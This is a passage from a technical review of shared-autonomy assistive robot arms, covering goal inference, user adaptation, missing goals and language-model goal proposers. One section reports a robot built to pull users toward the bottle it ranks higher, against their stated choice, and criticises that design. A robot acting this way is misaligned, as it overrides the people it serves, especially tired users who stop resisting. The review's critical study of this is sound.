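Researchers also still use the idea of acting on the whole belief. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes its problem as a special case of a POMDP in which the true goal is hidden. It trains a neural network to choose the blending weight from all the goal probabilities and the surroundings, so the robot can help before one goal stands out. But the network only sets how much weight the robot's command gets, whereas hindsight optimization looks for a movement that serves several goals at once.

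## What happens when users react to the assistance?

Most of the methods described so far model a user who pursues a fixed goal and steers as if the robot were not helping. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that this puts "the burden of goal inference entirely on the system". The assumption is convenient because without it the robot has to adapt to a user who is adapting to the robot. It also lets researchers record people steering without help, fit a model to the recordings and use that model when the robot helps.

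In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) use the term "stationarity assumption" for the idea that a user with a given goal steers the same way from the same position, with or without help. They argue that this is false. People who operate an assisted robot keep seeing it move in ways they did not command, and they learn from that. The assumption does allow the robot's help to change a user's commands by moving the hand, since a sensible command depends on where the hand is.

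### When commands stop meaning what they seem to

In the earlier two-goal example, A is at (−3, 4), B is at (3, 4) and the cost is distance. The software judges each command separately to keep the robot from confirming its own guesses. Suppose the user wants B and the robot has carried the hand halfway there, to (1.5, 2), but is moving faster than the user likes. The user pulls back half a unit to slow the hand down. That command is a detour of 1 unit on the way to B but only 0.41 units on the way to A. At a coefficient of 3, the software counts it as evidence favoring A over B by almost six to one. Users who fought the robot in the grasping study risked the same misreading whenever they objected to its route rather than its goal.

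Exaggeration can also mislead the robot. A user at (0, 0) who wants B and notices that the robot cannot distinguish it from A may push straight to the right. This works well with only two goals. But if there is a third object, C, at (6, 4), then with a coefficient of 3, moving one unit to the right gives C a probability of 0.69 and B only 0.30. Moving one unit straight towards B would have given B 0.52 and C 0.43.

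People also let go of the joystick when the robot is doing well. Javdani and colleagues' method treats a pause near an object as evidence that the user wants it. In Gopinath and Argall's 2020 system, the probabilities instead drift back towards equality when the user gives no commands. With five objects, that robot stops helping when no object has a probability above 0.24, so a satisfied user who lets go for long enough loses the help. In simulations, their method identified the goal 87.46% of the time, almost exactly as often as Jain and Argall's updating method, but this figure excludes periods without commands.

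A change of goal is harder still to detect if the robot caused it. Suppose the user wants B, the robot keeps pulling towards A, and the user gives up and accepts A. The user's later commands all favour A, so the software assigns A a high probability and its original inference appears correct.

### Popping bubbles with and without help

Aronson and Short tested the assumption in two experiments. In the first, 24 people, nearly all students, used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball around a screen and pop drifting bubbles. The ball could cross the screen in under a second, so it was hard to control precisely. Each person played three one-minute games, in an order that varied across participants. In one game, the user controlled the ball directly. In another, the software averaged the user's command with its own. In the third, the software alone moved the ball and used the key presses only as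 evidence of which bubble the person wanted.

People popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance (p < 10⁻¹² for every comparison). After each game they described how they had played, and the researchers sorted the answers by theme. The table shows how many of the 24 people gave each kind of answer.

| Reported strategy | Direct control | Average of both | Software moves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
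| Active control | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Random key presses | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With averaged control, many people aimed at a cluster of bubbles and left the precise steering to the software. When the software moved alone, some held down one key or pressed keys arbitrarily. The recorded input fits these accounts, since people changed direction most under direct control and least when the software moved alone.

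The reported strategies are better evidence against the stationarity assumption than the recordings, which would not disprove it on their own. Assistance took the ball to different places, where even a user who hadn't changed how they steered would have pressed different keys. Someone who presses keys at random, however, isn't steering towards any bubble, and the noisy-rational model can describe this only with a coefficient near zero.

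People scored best in the condition where ten of them reported giving random input. The system could work with meaningless commands because every bubble was worth the same, so a wrong guess about the user's goal barely affected the score. But if someone wanted one of three bites of food on a plate and pressed keys at random, the robot would serve the wrong one about two times in three.

### A robot arm that pulled the wrong way

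For their second experiment, Aronson and Short put a Kinova arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to use it to pick up one of two cups of sweets. They analysed data from 30 people. The assistance was deliberately wrong, with a goal set that contained three arbitrary points in a triangle around the cups but neither cup. At first, the user's command and the robot's had equal weight. Participants steered the hand above a cup, pressed a button to lower it, and could still correct its position on the way down.

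In the first four attempts, people grasped a cup 42 times out of 120 (35%). For the next four attempts, the researchers adjusted the difficulty to each person's results.

| Second set of attempts | People | Weight of user's command | Successes | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, at half speed | 16 | 0.8 | 61 of 64 | 10.6 s |
| Unchanged | 9 | 0.5 | 16 of 36 | 14.9 s |
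| Harder, at 1.5 times the speed | 5 | 0.2 | 10 of 20 | 26.4 s |

Everyone succeeded at least once. Aronson and Short argue that this would have been impossible for people who steered as if they had direct control, which seems too strong. With equal weights, a user who always pushes at full strength towards the cup is never carried further from it, so ordinary correction by eye can bring the hand close. But someone steering as if they had direct control would let go once the hand was above the cup, and the hand would then usually drift away.

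Success also rose slightly with practice. People averaged 0.3 more successes in the later halves of the two sets than in the earlier halves (p < 0.03). But the study had no condition without assistance, so they may just have been getting used to the arm. Some had also watched others before their turn.

Several participants said that they first moved the arm around to see how it responded. These movements had no goal, but software designed for goal-directed commands would still treat them as evidence of one. In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019), participants controlling a race car and a balancing robot deliberately operated at the edge of safety, and sometimes worked against the system, to find out whether the assistance was reliable. They were much more cautious without assistance. This was an informal observation, and nobody had explained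 to the participants how the assistance worked.

### Treating the assistance as part of the machine

The control-theoretic analysis by Aronson and Short needs no assumption about how users respond, because it treats only the robot and its software as one machine. This machine has a hidden part, the belief, which changes with every command and affects how the hand moves next. To learn to operate the machine, a user also has to learn how the belief behaves.

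This helps to explain the results with the misleading arm. To hold the hand still against full-strength assistance, a user has to push as hard as the joystick allows when the weights are equal, and a quarter as hard at the easier level. At the harder level they would have to push four times as hard as the joystick allows. The five people who reached that level still succeeded half the time, so they can't have done it by force alone.

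They may have used the assistance itself. As long as no false goal dominated, the three pulls cancelled at some point inside the triangle, and users could move that point by changing the belief. Some participants described looking for a position where the hand would stay still, and one said they hardly needed to touch the stick after that. The researchers had not designed these resting places. Some of the five may also have caught the cup as the hand passed over it.

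If users learn how the system behaves, a more accurate predictor isn't always an improvement. Aronson and Short point out that a more complex system may suit more tasks but be harder for the user to understand and control. They acknowledge that their tasks were simple enough to learn in minutes, so people may adapt less successfully to a complicated task.

Another response is to keep modelling the user but learn the model from assisted movements. *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy* (Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa) starts from a model of unassisted steering and changes it as little as possible to match how people behave with help. The robot can then avoid actions that the model predicts the user will resist. Better assistance will change people's behaviour again, so the procedure alternates between collecting data and updating the model, keeping all earlier data. The paper proposes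 a test in a simple grid world but reports no results.

### A robot that tries to change the user's mind

The methods above assume that the user has chosen the right goal. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption too, because a user may choose an unstable grasp or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. The robot tries to lead the user to the goal it rates higher, but follows the user's choice if the user insists.

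The robot needs an estimate of how willing the user is to switch, which the researchers call adaptability. With $q$ for adaptability, the model of the user is:

$$P(\text{user's next goal}) = \begin{cases} q & \text{for the goal the robot seems to pursue} \\ 1-q & \text{for the user's present goal} \end{cases}$$

The model also has bounded memory, meaning that the user judges what the robot is doing only from its last few actions. In the experiment the researchers used just the last one, because most people who switched did so in response to the robot's previous movement. The robot can observe neither the user's goal nor $q$, so it keeps a joint belief about both. When the robot moves right, low values of $q$ become more probable if the user keeps pushing left, and high values become more probable if the user starts pushing right.

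In this system the joystick does not move the arm directly, so a robot rewarded only for reaching the better goal could ignore the user completely. The researchers therefore added a penalty for disagreement. Reaching the better goal earned 11 points and reaching the other earned 10, while each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32.

These numbers determine how long the robot insists. A user with adaptability $q$ takes $1/q$ steps on average to give in. If we ignore the lower value the method places on later rewards, insisting is worthwhile when $0.32/q$ is less than the one point to be gained, which means $q$ must be above about a third. The robot should therefore insist with a user whose adaptability is 0.5 and comply with one whose adaptability is 0.25.

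Near the end of the movement, the robot can gain by finishing even if the user never gives in. When it is three steps from its preferred goal, for example, it can lose at most 0.96 points through disagreement. This happened in simulations with some completely stubborn users, who began by moving forwards, which suited both goals. By the time the robot recognized that they were stubborn, it was close to its own goal and carried on. The penalty is also smaller when the robot's movement is ambiguous, because the user can see the disagreement less clearly.

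### Clearing two bottles from a table

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method with 51 people, who used a joystick to have a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person said beforehand which bottle the robot should take first. The researchers then defined the other bottle as the better goal, to imitate a case where, say, one bottle is too heavy. Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots. One always took its own choice of bottle, one always followed the user, and the third used mutual adaptation.

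With mutual adaptation, 12 of 16 people ended up at the robot's choice at least once, and 9 did so in the last trial. When the robot followed the user instead, 15 of 17 people kept to their own choice throughout. Only one of the people who changed under mutual adaptation gave a reason unrelated to the robot, so the robot's behaviour influenced people.

Mutual adaptation scored significantly better than following the user and significantly worse than the fixed robot (p ≤ 0.001 for both). The score counted how often the arm reached the bottle the person had not chosen, so a higher score means that people gave way to the robot more often. No bottle was actually heavier or harder to grasp.

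People rated their trust in the mutually adapting robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than for the fixed robot (p = 0.010), and felt they collaborated better with it (p = 0.017). Neither rating differed significantly from those for the robot that followed the user. But with groups this small, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.7 points or more, so it is quite possible that people trusted the mutually adapting robot somewhat less than the one that followed them.

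The comparison with the fixed robot has another weakness. According to the paper, the researchers warned participants in the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. The people with the fixed robot needed this warning most but apparently did not get it, so some of their distrust may have come from surprise.

### Does the robot have the right to insist?

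One objection is that the user chose a bottle and the robot tried to change that choice. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may guide people "against the human's own preference". They argue that users can be wrong about what will work, and that the robot preserves users' trust by giving way to those who insist. A designer can also make the robot only assist by setting adaptability to zero and valuing the goals equally.

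The defence is good when the robot has information about how to reach the user's goal. Few people want an unstable grasp, and a user who learns that the cup will slip would probably choose another grasp. The defence is much weaker when the choice is a matter of taste, such as which bite to eat. The designer sets the robot's ranking of goals, and the method cannot check whether the user would agree with it.

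Giving way is also poor evidence of agreement. A person who finds the joystick tiring may stop pushing because resisting is too much work. The model would record this person as highly adaptable, and the robot would insist more. This is a serious problem for the people these arms are meant to help, and the experiment did not examine it. Continued trust does not settle whether the robot was right to insist, since people can trust a system that steers them away from what they wanted. When the robot has a reason for its choice, telling the user that the left bottle is too heavy would respect the user's choice better than pulling to the right.

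The model for the bottle task needed only 520 combinations of robot position, user goal and adaptability, but Javdani and colleagues consider this kind of model too demanding to compute for continuous movement. This is one reason they keep the simpler assumption about users.

### Getting a more informative command

In active disambiguation, the robot also tries to influence the user, but only to find out what they want. It can take a detour with its hand or, as in Gopinath and Argall's system, switch the user to the control mode that should reveal the most about their goal.

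The system scores each mode. The short-term half of the score is the product of the highest goal probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the sum of the gaps between all pairs. In the two-goal example, moving forwards leaves both probabilities at 0.5, so this product is zero. Moving right brings them to 0.77 and 0.23 with a coefficient of 1, which gives 0.77 × 0.54 × 0.54, or about 0.22. The other half of the score estimates how quickly the probabilities would separate if the movement continued. In this example, the system would choose sideways motion, which the user needs anyway to reach either goal.

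Javdani and colleagues argue against making the robot seek information, because people resent being treated as a source of answers. Results from the eight people who tried Gopinath and Argall's system do not clearly support this. They overwhelmingly preferred the system to making every mode switch themselves, and their average rating for how much they liked operating in the modes it chose was 5 out of 7. They tended to ask for a switch early in a movement, when the robot had the least information.

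But only four of the eight called the system user-friendly. Each request took 2 to 2.5 seconds to compute, and people could not see why the robot had chosen a mode. Some left the chosen mode without using it. The researchers suspect that they did not understand how their commands could help the robot, although the training had explained the purpose of the switch.

The system acted only on request, so it is also a weak test of the argument about resentment, which applies more to a robot that interrupts people or moves their hand along a detour. Gopinath and Argall planned a version that switches modes automatically, which users might like much less.

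### How far ahead does the user think?

A user who anticipates the robot may also expect the robot to anticipate them. Level-k models stop this regress after a fixed number of steps. At the lowest level, the person acts as if the robot were absent, as the standard model assumes. The robot computes its best response to that person, a person at the next level chooses the best response to that robot, and so on.

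In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) compute five levels of human behaviour in advance. During the task, the software compares the observed motion with what each level would have produced and updates the probability of each. It then chooses the robot action that minimizes the average cost over all five levels, much as hindsight optimization averages over goals.

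The researchers tested the software on simulated users, not people. They simulated these users by mixing the same five levels that the software was designed to detect, which made them much easier to recognize than real people would be. One task was to bring an abstract mathematical system to rest. The other was to move a two-joint arm to a set position, with the simulated user pushing its end and the robot driving its joints.

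In the abstract task, the method's total cost was 40.1% lower than when the robot responded only to the most probable level, and 27.5% lower than when it averaged its stored responses to all the levels. Most of the reduction came from the robot's effort. The simulated person worked about 4% harder than with the first alternative and 8% harder than with the second, whereas an assistive robot should work harder so that the user can work less. For the arm, the cost was 11 with the new method and hundreds of thousands with the alternatives, but this gap reflects how badly the alternatives behaved more than the value of modelling the user.

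The software estimated the mix of levels well in the abstract task but less accurately for the arm. In both tasks, the robot knew the person's goal from the start, and the goal never changed. The method therefore deals with how a person reasons about the robot but not with inferring the person's goal, which is what makes shared control difficult. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues say that allowing for uncertain intentions would require more computation and possibly new training.

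### Do people try to inform the robot?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes assistance games, in which a person and a machine share an objective that only the person knows. The machine learns from the person's actions, and the person can take this into account when choosing them. The paper shows that the person's best action is not always the one they would take alone, because a less direct action may teach the machine more and lead to a better overall result.

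In the two-goal example, a user who wants B could push one unit to the right before heading for it. This makes the trip 0.47 units longer but is stronger evidence for B than moving one unit straight towards B. The detour is worth making if it leads the robot to give much more help, whereas the standard model treats the same push as just a small error.

Aronson and Short's experiments test one part of such a game, whether people change their behaviour to suit the machine, but not whether people try to inform it. People had little reason to inform it in the bubble game, since any bubble would do, and they could not in the cup task, because the software had no cup in its goal set. Gopinath and Argall's study comes closer to testing this. Its participants knew that the robot was trying to identify the goal and could ask for a mode that would help it. But the robot chose the mode, and the study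 did not measure whether people then moved in a way meant to reveal the goal.

The bottle experiment differs fundamentally from an assistance game because the robot had its own ranking of the goals, and the person's wishes mattered only through the penalty for disagreement. In the level-k simulations, the person's and robot's objectives closely matched, but the robot already knew the goal, so the person had nothing to teach it.

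A direct test would be to place objects so that the most efficient path doesn't show which one the user wants, then compare how people steer when the robot uses their commands to infer the goal and when it does not. If they take a more revealing path only when the robot is inferring the goal, they are informing it on purpose. The software would then need a user model that accounts for this. Otherwise, when a user exaggerates a movement to make the goal clear, the software could infer that they want the next object along.

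## What happens when the user's goal is not among those the robot considers?

If someone in the fork experiment wanted the napkin, which is not in the goal set, the software would usually assign a high probability to one of the bites, because Bayes' rule divides each goal's score by the total for the listed goals. The probabilities therefore add up to 1 even when every goal fits badly.

### Confidence in the least bad goal

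In the two-goal example, with A at (−3, 4), B at (3, 4) and a coefficient $\beta$ of 3, suppose the user wants a napkin at (4, −3) that is not in the goal set. The user starts at (0, 0) and moves straight towards the napkin, at right angles to the direct line to B and almost directly away from A. The scores below are $e^{-\beta \times \text{detour}}$, which is 1 for a movement with no detour.

| Movement towards the napkin | Score for A | Score for B | Belief in B |
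|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.0027 | 0.037 | 0.93 |
| Two units | 0.000007 | 0.0008 | 0.99 |

The movement fits both goals badly, and the fit gets worse with each step. B's probability rises anyway because A fits even worse. After moving two units, the hand is farther from B than it was at the start, yet a robot that assists in proportion to its belief would pull towards B at almost full strength. Hindsight optimization has the same problem because it averages over the same two goals.

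A designer could add a "something else" entry with a fixed score. If that score were 0.1 for each unit of movement, the entry would have a probability of 0.72 after one unit and 0.93 after two. But if the designer sets the score too high, the robot gives up on clumsy users, and if it is too low, the entry never becomes the most probable.

### Testing each goal on its own

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, judge how well each goal fits before comparing it with the others. Their method, CASA, doesn't fix the rationality coefficient in advance. For each goal $g$ it estimates the value that best explains the user's input:

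$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{t\,k}{2\,(\lambda + \text{detour}_g)}$$

Here $t$ is the number of time steps so far, $k$ is the number of dimensions in the robot's action, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite when the path is perfect. The formula includes $t$ because even a good user's small errors add up over time.

In the napkin example, if we count each unit of movement as one step in two dimensions and leave out λ, the estimate for B is 0.91 after one unit and 0.84 after two. The estimate for A is 0.51 both times. If a user headed for B with a wobble that added 0.1 units over two steps, the estimate for B would be 20.

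CASA gives the user's command a weight of $1/\hat\beta$, where $\hat\beta$ is the estimate for the most likely goal, or full weight if $\hat\beta$ is below 1. The user who wants the napkin therefore keeps full control, while for the user who wants B, the robot's command has a weight of 0.95. Measuring the cost in centimetres instead of metres would make every estimate 100 times smaller, so the cut-off at 1 works only if the designer has scaled the costs suitably.

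When the estimates for all goals fall below a threshold, the robot asks the user to demonstrate the task. It learns a cost function from the demonstrations by inverse optimal control and adds it to the goal set. Unlike a target position alone, a cost function can describe a skill such as pouring.

In a case study on a simulated JACO arm, Zurek and colleagues gave the software an ideal path to an unlisted goal. The belief in one of the two listed goals quickly rose to 1, and a rule based on that belief would have left the user with no control. CASA's estimates stayed low enough for the user to keep full control. Blending based on distance also failed, because the user's path passed near a listed goal and the robot pulled towards that goal.

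Eleven people, most with a technical background, then tried CASA, policy blending and no assistance. They used a keyboard and the simulator because the pandemic prevented them from using a real arm. The researchers counted key presses and measured how far each path strayed from a reference path they had shown beforehand.

- With a listed goal, CASA needed fewer key presses than no assistance (p < 0.0001) and produced less error (p = 0.0013). It did about as well as policy blending.
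- With an unlisted goal or skill, CASA beat policy blending on key presses (p = 0.0005) and error (p = 0.005). It was almost indistinguishable from no assistance.
- After five demonstrations of each new task, CASA reduced key presses compared with no assistance. For pouring it also made the movement significantly smoother, but for simply reaching the new goal it improved neither smoothness nor error.

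Policy blending produced the smoothest paths in the pouring task before CASA had learned the task. But according to the researchers, it forced people to the wrong goal, so they never poured. A robot can evidently score well on smoothness while stopping people from doing what they want.

Participants rated CASA before learning about as poorly as the other methods on the unlisted tasks. That is fair, because handing back control prevents harm but doesn't help the user do the task. The user has to perform an unlisted task five times unaided before the robot can help with it, which may be a lot to ask of someone who finds direct teleoperation exhausting. Zurek and colleagues also acknowledge that a user with a listed goal but very noisy input can look like a user with a new goal. That user would lose assistance because of the errors it is supposed to correct.

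### Finding the goals with a camera

If the main problem is that someone wrote the list of goals in advance, the robot can make its own list. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, did this with a single depth camera on the robot's wrist. "Zero-shot" means that the system needs no demonstrations or training for the task. The software removes the table from the camera's three-dimensional image, uses an object detector to count the objects, and divides the remaining points into that many clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a goal. The detector can mislabel objects as long as it counts them correctly.

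For each goal, the software calculates a confidence:

$$c = 0.3 \times (\text{agreement with the user's command}) + 0.7 \times e^{-\text{distance}}$$

The robot blends in its own command for the goal with the highest confidence. The weight on that command rises with the confidence but never exceeds 0.8. All the confidences can be low at once because the software doesn't scale them to sum to 1. Near an object, however, distance largely determines the confidence. If distance is in metres, the software gives the wrong object a confidence of 0.37 when the robot's hand is 5 cm away, even while the user pushes directly away from it at full strength.

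Eighteen people from a university campus compared the camera system with direct teleoperation and with the same assistance using a list of object positions supplied in advance. All three used a joystick and a Kinova arm. In one task, participants moved two objects onto pedestals and the supplied list was correct. The camera system was faster than direct teleoperation in this task (p = 0.03) and needed less user input (p < 0.001). A non-inferiority test indicated that it was at most 8.27 seconds (10.5%) slower than the version with the supplied list.

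In another task, the target stood behind two other objects, and the supplied list contained only those two. Belsare and colleagues designed this task to be easy for direct teleoperation and hard for the version with the faulty list.

| Rating out of 7 | Direct teleoperation | Faulty list | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.33 | 2.06 | 5.06 |
| Frustration | 1.61 | 5.28 | 2.11 |
| Feeling in control | 5.78 | 4.06 | 4.67 |

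The camera system was faster than the version with the faulty list and needed less input (p < 0.001 for both). With the faulty list, the robot alternated between the two wrong objects, and one user complained that it was "stuck in an infinite loop". The researchers say people could still overpower the robot because of the 0.8 limit. Nobody preferred the version with the faulty list, and 38% preferred direct teleoperation.

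The results show how much harm a missing goal can do, but they are weaker evidence for the camera system, because the researchers chose which goals to leave off the rival system's list. In the remaining task, a person kept adding drinks to a table while the user shelved them, so the supplied list became outdated rather than incomplete. The camera system did not significantly reduce time or effort in that task. In every task, the researchers also supplied the places where objects could go, so the robot found only half of its goals by itself. The camera system's list still omits anything it doesn't detect as an object, such as an empty spot on the table.

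### Letting a model list the goals

A camera can detect a door, but not whether the user wants to push it or press the button beside it. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, to list plausible combinations of a skill and an object. If the gripper is empty, for example, the model should leave out "place". While the user steers, a second model picks one entry from the list based on recent images, which have arrows drawn on them to show the gripper's motion.

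The software runs this second step several times in parallel. If enough of the answers agree, the robot says its suggestion aloud, and the user accepts or rejects it with a key. If the user accepts, the robot takes over and performs one of eight skills, such as picking, pouring or pushing a door open. Otherwise the user keeps steering.

Thirteen able-bodied people used a six-axis input device to control a wheeled, two-armed robot in three tasks, including fetching a jar of pasta and pouring the pasta into a container. The comparison included a method that picks the nearest goal and a recursive Bayesian method like Jain and Argall's distance-only version. Both methods were built for grasping, so Liu and colleagues used CASPER to select the skill and the two methods to select only the object.

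| Average over three tasks | Direct teleoperation | Nearest goal | Recursive Bayesian | CASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 76.4% | 40.3% | 45.0% | 88.9% |
| Completion time | 256.0 s | 248.0 s | 253.1 s | 218.5 s |

CASPER's success rate was significantly higher than each of the others (p < 0.05). Participants were also more satisfied with it and reported less workload than with direct teleoperation on every scale except their own performance. The two older methods did far worse than no assistance. They often chose whatever the gripper was approaching, such as a box of sweetener as the place to pour pasta.

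That failure isn't a flaw in the noisy-rational model itself, because Bayes' rule can include common sense through the prior, $P(g)$. Suppose the user's movement favours a laptop over a pot by 3 to 1, but people are 100 times more likely to pour pasta into a pot. The pot is then about 33 times more likely to be the goal. The older methods had no such prior. In tests on recorded movements, adding a noisy-rational model of the joystick commands to the Bayesian method made little difference to its average accuracy, which suggests that the method was missing knowledge of the scene.

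CASPER still chooses from a closed list, although it makes a new one for each situation. Liu and colleagues instruct the second model to choose only from the first model's list. If the user's goal is not on the list, the safeguards are disagreement among the second model's answers and the user's right to refuse. Participants complained about slow responses, and some said the robot could infer their goal correctly and then fail at the task, leaving the arm in a position that was harder to control.

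### Revising the list during the task

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (September 2026) combines a changing list of possible goals with Bayesian updating. It uses a particle filter, which tracks something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses and regularly replacing them. Each guess is a goal, such as "open the oven".

The software gives a language model a written description of the scene and the user's actions so far, and requests many proposals for the user's goal in parallel. It groups proposals that mean the same thing and stops when the share of proposals that have appeared only once drops to 5%. This estimates whether more sampling would produce new goals, but not whether the list contains the user's goal. Goals that the model proposes more often start with higher weights.

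The user's joystick commands then update the weights:

$$P(\text{command} \mid g) \propto e^{\,\beta\,(\cos\theta_g + 1)}$$

$\theta_g$ is the angle between the user's command and the movement the robot would make for goal $g$. The robot assists when one goal's weight exceeds 0.8, and no weight can go above 0.95. Even then, the robot's command counts for only 0.1 in the blend, so the user can always override it. If the command points away from the robot's movement for every listed goal, the robot gives no help, and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals.

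Once the hand has moved a little, this test detects a user who wants the napkin, because the user's push then points slightly away from both A and B. It would miss a user who wants an unlisted object at (6, 4). That user's push would point almost directly at B (a cosine of 0.94), and with β at 1, two updates would raise B's probability from 0.5 to 0.88. The robot would then help the user move towards B, though only gently.

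Twelve people used a joystick to do tabletop tasks with this method, direct teleoperation, CASPER and SAPS. SAPS combines joystick input with a vision-language-action model and a spoken goal. A trial counted as a success if it took less than 90 seconds. In two scenes where the robot had suitable skills, the new method succeeded more often than CASPER and SAPS and took less time. It also identified the goal more accurately than CASPER, which one participant said "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

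In a third scene, the robot started without any skills. The language model wrote them as short programs, using the user's movements as examples, and the success rate reached 100% by the third attempt. SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time, but people repeated the scene only with the new method, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

The new method's success rates and total times were similar to those of direct teleoperation, but people spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it overall, which suggests that they valued having less to do even when they didn't finish sooner. The robot used printed markers on the objects to identify and locate them, so the experiment left out the errors that a camera would add.

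### What does the delay cost?

A user can move a joystick many times while a large model produces one answer. To measure this delay, the particle-filter study divided the time each system spent assisting by the time its language model spent inferring goals. The study's new method had a higher ratio than CASPER, but the ratio doesn't measure speed alone, because a wrong guess also lowers it by forcing the software to infer the goal again. CASPER also ran on a different model from the one its designers had used, which may have hurt its performance.

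Smaller, specialized models can shorten the wait. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on 5,500 recorded robot episodes to describe both the current action, such as picking up an apple, and its purpose, such as putting the apple on a plate. The model writes these descriptions without choosing from a list of candidates. Each prediction took about 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 seconds for two general OpenAI models accessed over the internet.

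It was also more accurate. Its descriptions of the purpose scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means that the predicted and correct descriptions have the same meaning, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, so general models still infer this kind of intention poorly from pictures alone. When a robot took over five real tasks using predictions the operator had approved, people spent 34.6% less time steering than with GPT-4o's predictions and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna's. Each model had only five trials per task, but all three were used with the same kind of robot controller, so this is unusually direct evidence that better inference saves effort.

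### Being right is not the same as helping

*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) tested inference without assistance. One operator used a joystick and camera views to make tea, fetch medicine and pack belongings with a real arm. The researchers then replayed the recordings through their software at the original speed. GUIDER finds candidate objects or grasping points in the depth camera's image, discards those the gripper couldn't grasp, and updates the probabilities of the rest as the hand moves.

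The true target was among the candidates in all 20 steps. On average, GUIDER settled on it after 3.7 seconds, which was 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. From then on, the prediction was right 96.4% of the time. Small, similar tea bags were the hardest case, and in one such step the prediction was right only 67.4% of the time.

The 3.7 seconds start only after the software has analysed the scene. That analysis took another 4.9 seconds on average, so the operator held the arm still for 10 seconds before each step. Updating the probabilities after a movement took only about 0.15 milliseconds. GUIDER also keeps the candidates fixed during each attempt, so it would miss an object that someone put down halfway through.

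The 3.7 seconds also mark when the guess became correct and stayed correct. The researchers could identify that moment only because they knew the target, and a robot helping a user would not have that information to confirm its guess. In three of the 20 steps, the prediction was correct at 0.0 seconds, before the operator's movement could have revealed anything, which is not surprising with two packs of medicine on the table.

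Kenny and colleagues call the study a feasibility test and plan to connect the predictions to assistance later. Until they do, the 49.6 seconds are only time in which a robot could help, and nobody knows how much of that time a user would want it to take. Prediction and assistance have to be measured separately, because CASPER sometimes guessed correctly what a user wanted and then failed at the grasp or push.

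### Has learned judgement replaced the noisy-rational model?

These systems only partly replace the noisy-rational model. CASA keeps it and estimates its coefficient. The particle filter keeps its exponential form but uses direction instead of path cost, and a language model chooses the goals. Even *Assistron*, whose users say their goal aloud, treats the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the intended action, with a likelihood that falls exponentially as the squared error grows. The camera system of Belsare and colleagues uses a hand-tuned score instead. CASPER and the model by Jia and colleagues rely on learned judgement to interpret the user's movements.

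The replacement makes it harder to know how far to trust the guess. Confidence is calibrated if the robot is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Agreement among CASPER's answers doesn't guarantee this, because they come from the same model and can share a mistake. If the model misidentifies a bag as a basket, querying it ten times may give the same wrong answer each time. The agreement check is still a useful filter, since it reduced false predictions in CASPER's tests, but Liu and colleagues leave a proper measure of uncertainty to future work. The model by Jia and colleagues produces a sentence with no probability and relies on the operator to approve it.

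Using Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that the noisy-rational systems' probabilities are calibrated. In the particle filter, a goal's starting weight reflects how often a language model proposes it, not how often people want it. The software also averages each command over one second and updates the weights at every time step, so it counts the same push many times. The 0.95 limit restricts the resulting overconfidence but doesn't correct it. However, the noisy-rational model does give each goal a score before normalization, and CASA shows that this score can reveal that the user's goal is missing from the robot's set when the final probabilities don't.

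A language model is therefore better suited to proposing goals and judging which are plausible than to replacing the evidence in the user's commands. The particle-filter study supports this, but its comparison with CASPER changed too many things at once to prove it. Liu and colleagues suggest improving confidence with conformal prediction, which uses errors on past examples to produce a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. For an assistive arm, those examples would have to come from people who have the same impairments as its intended users and use the same joystick or switch, and include goals that the system had failed to list.

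## Do people with motor impairments do better with assistance, and do they want it?

Able-bodied volunteers can usually complete an experimental task without the robot's help, so assistance mostly saves them time and effort, but the intended users often can't complete it unaided. One participant in the feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues had access to a Kinova arm with no autonomous features. He estimated that he would need 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit with the arm and bring it to his mouth. Trials with the study's robot took a minute and a half on average.

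### Why able-bodied results may not carry over

One reason is the input device. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, tested several devices on able-bodied volunteers to choose one for people with spinal cord injuries. The volunteers were significantly faster with a touch screen than with a trackball alone. But most people with such injuries can't move their fingers precisely enough to use a touch screen, so the researchers chose a trackball with a separate large switch, or speech for those who couldn't use their hands. The volunteers did about as well with these as with the touch screen. The researchers concluded that speech would put nobody at a disadvantage, but a test on able-bodied people can't establish that for people with spinal cord injuries.

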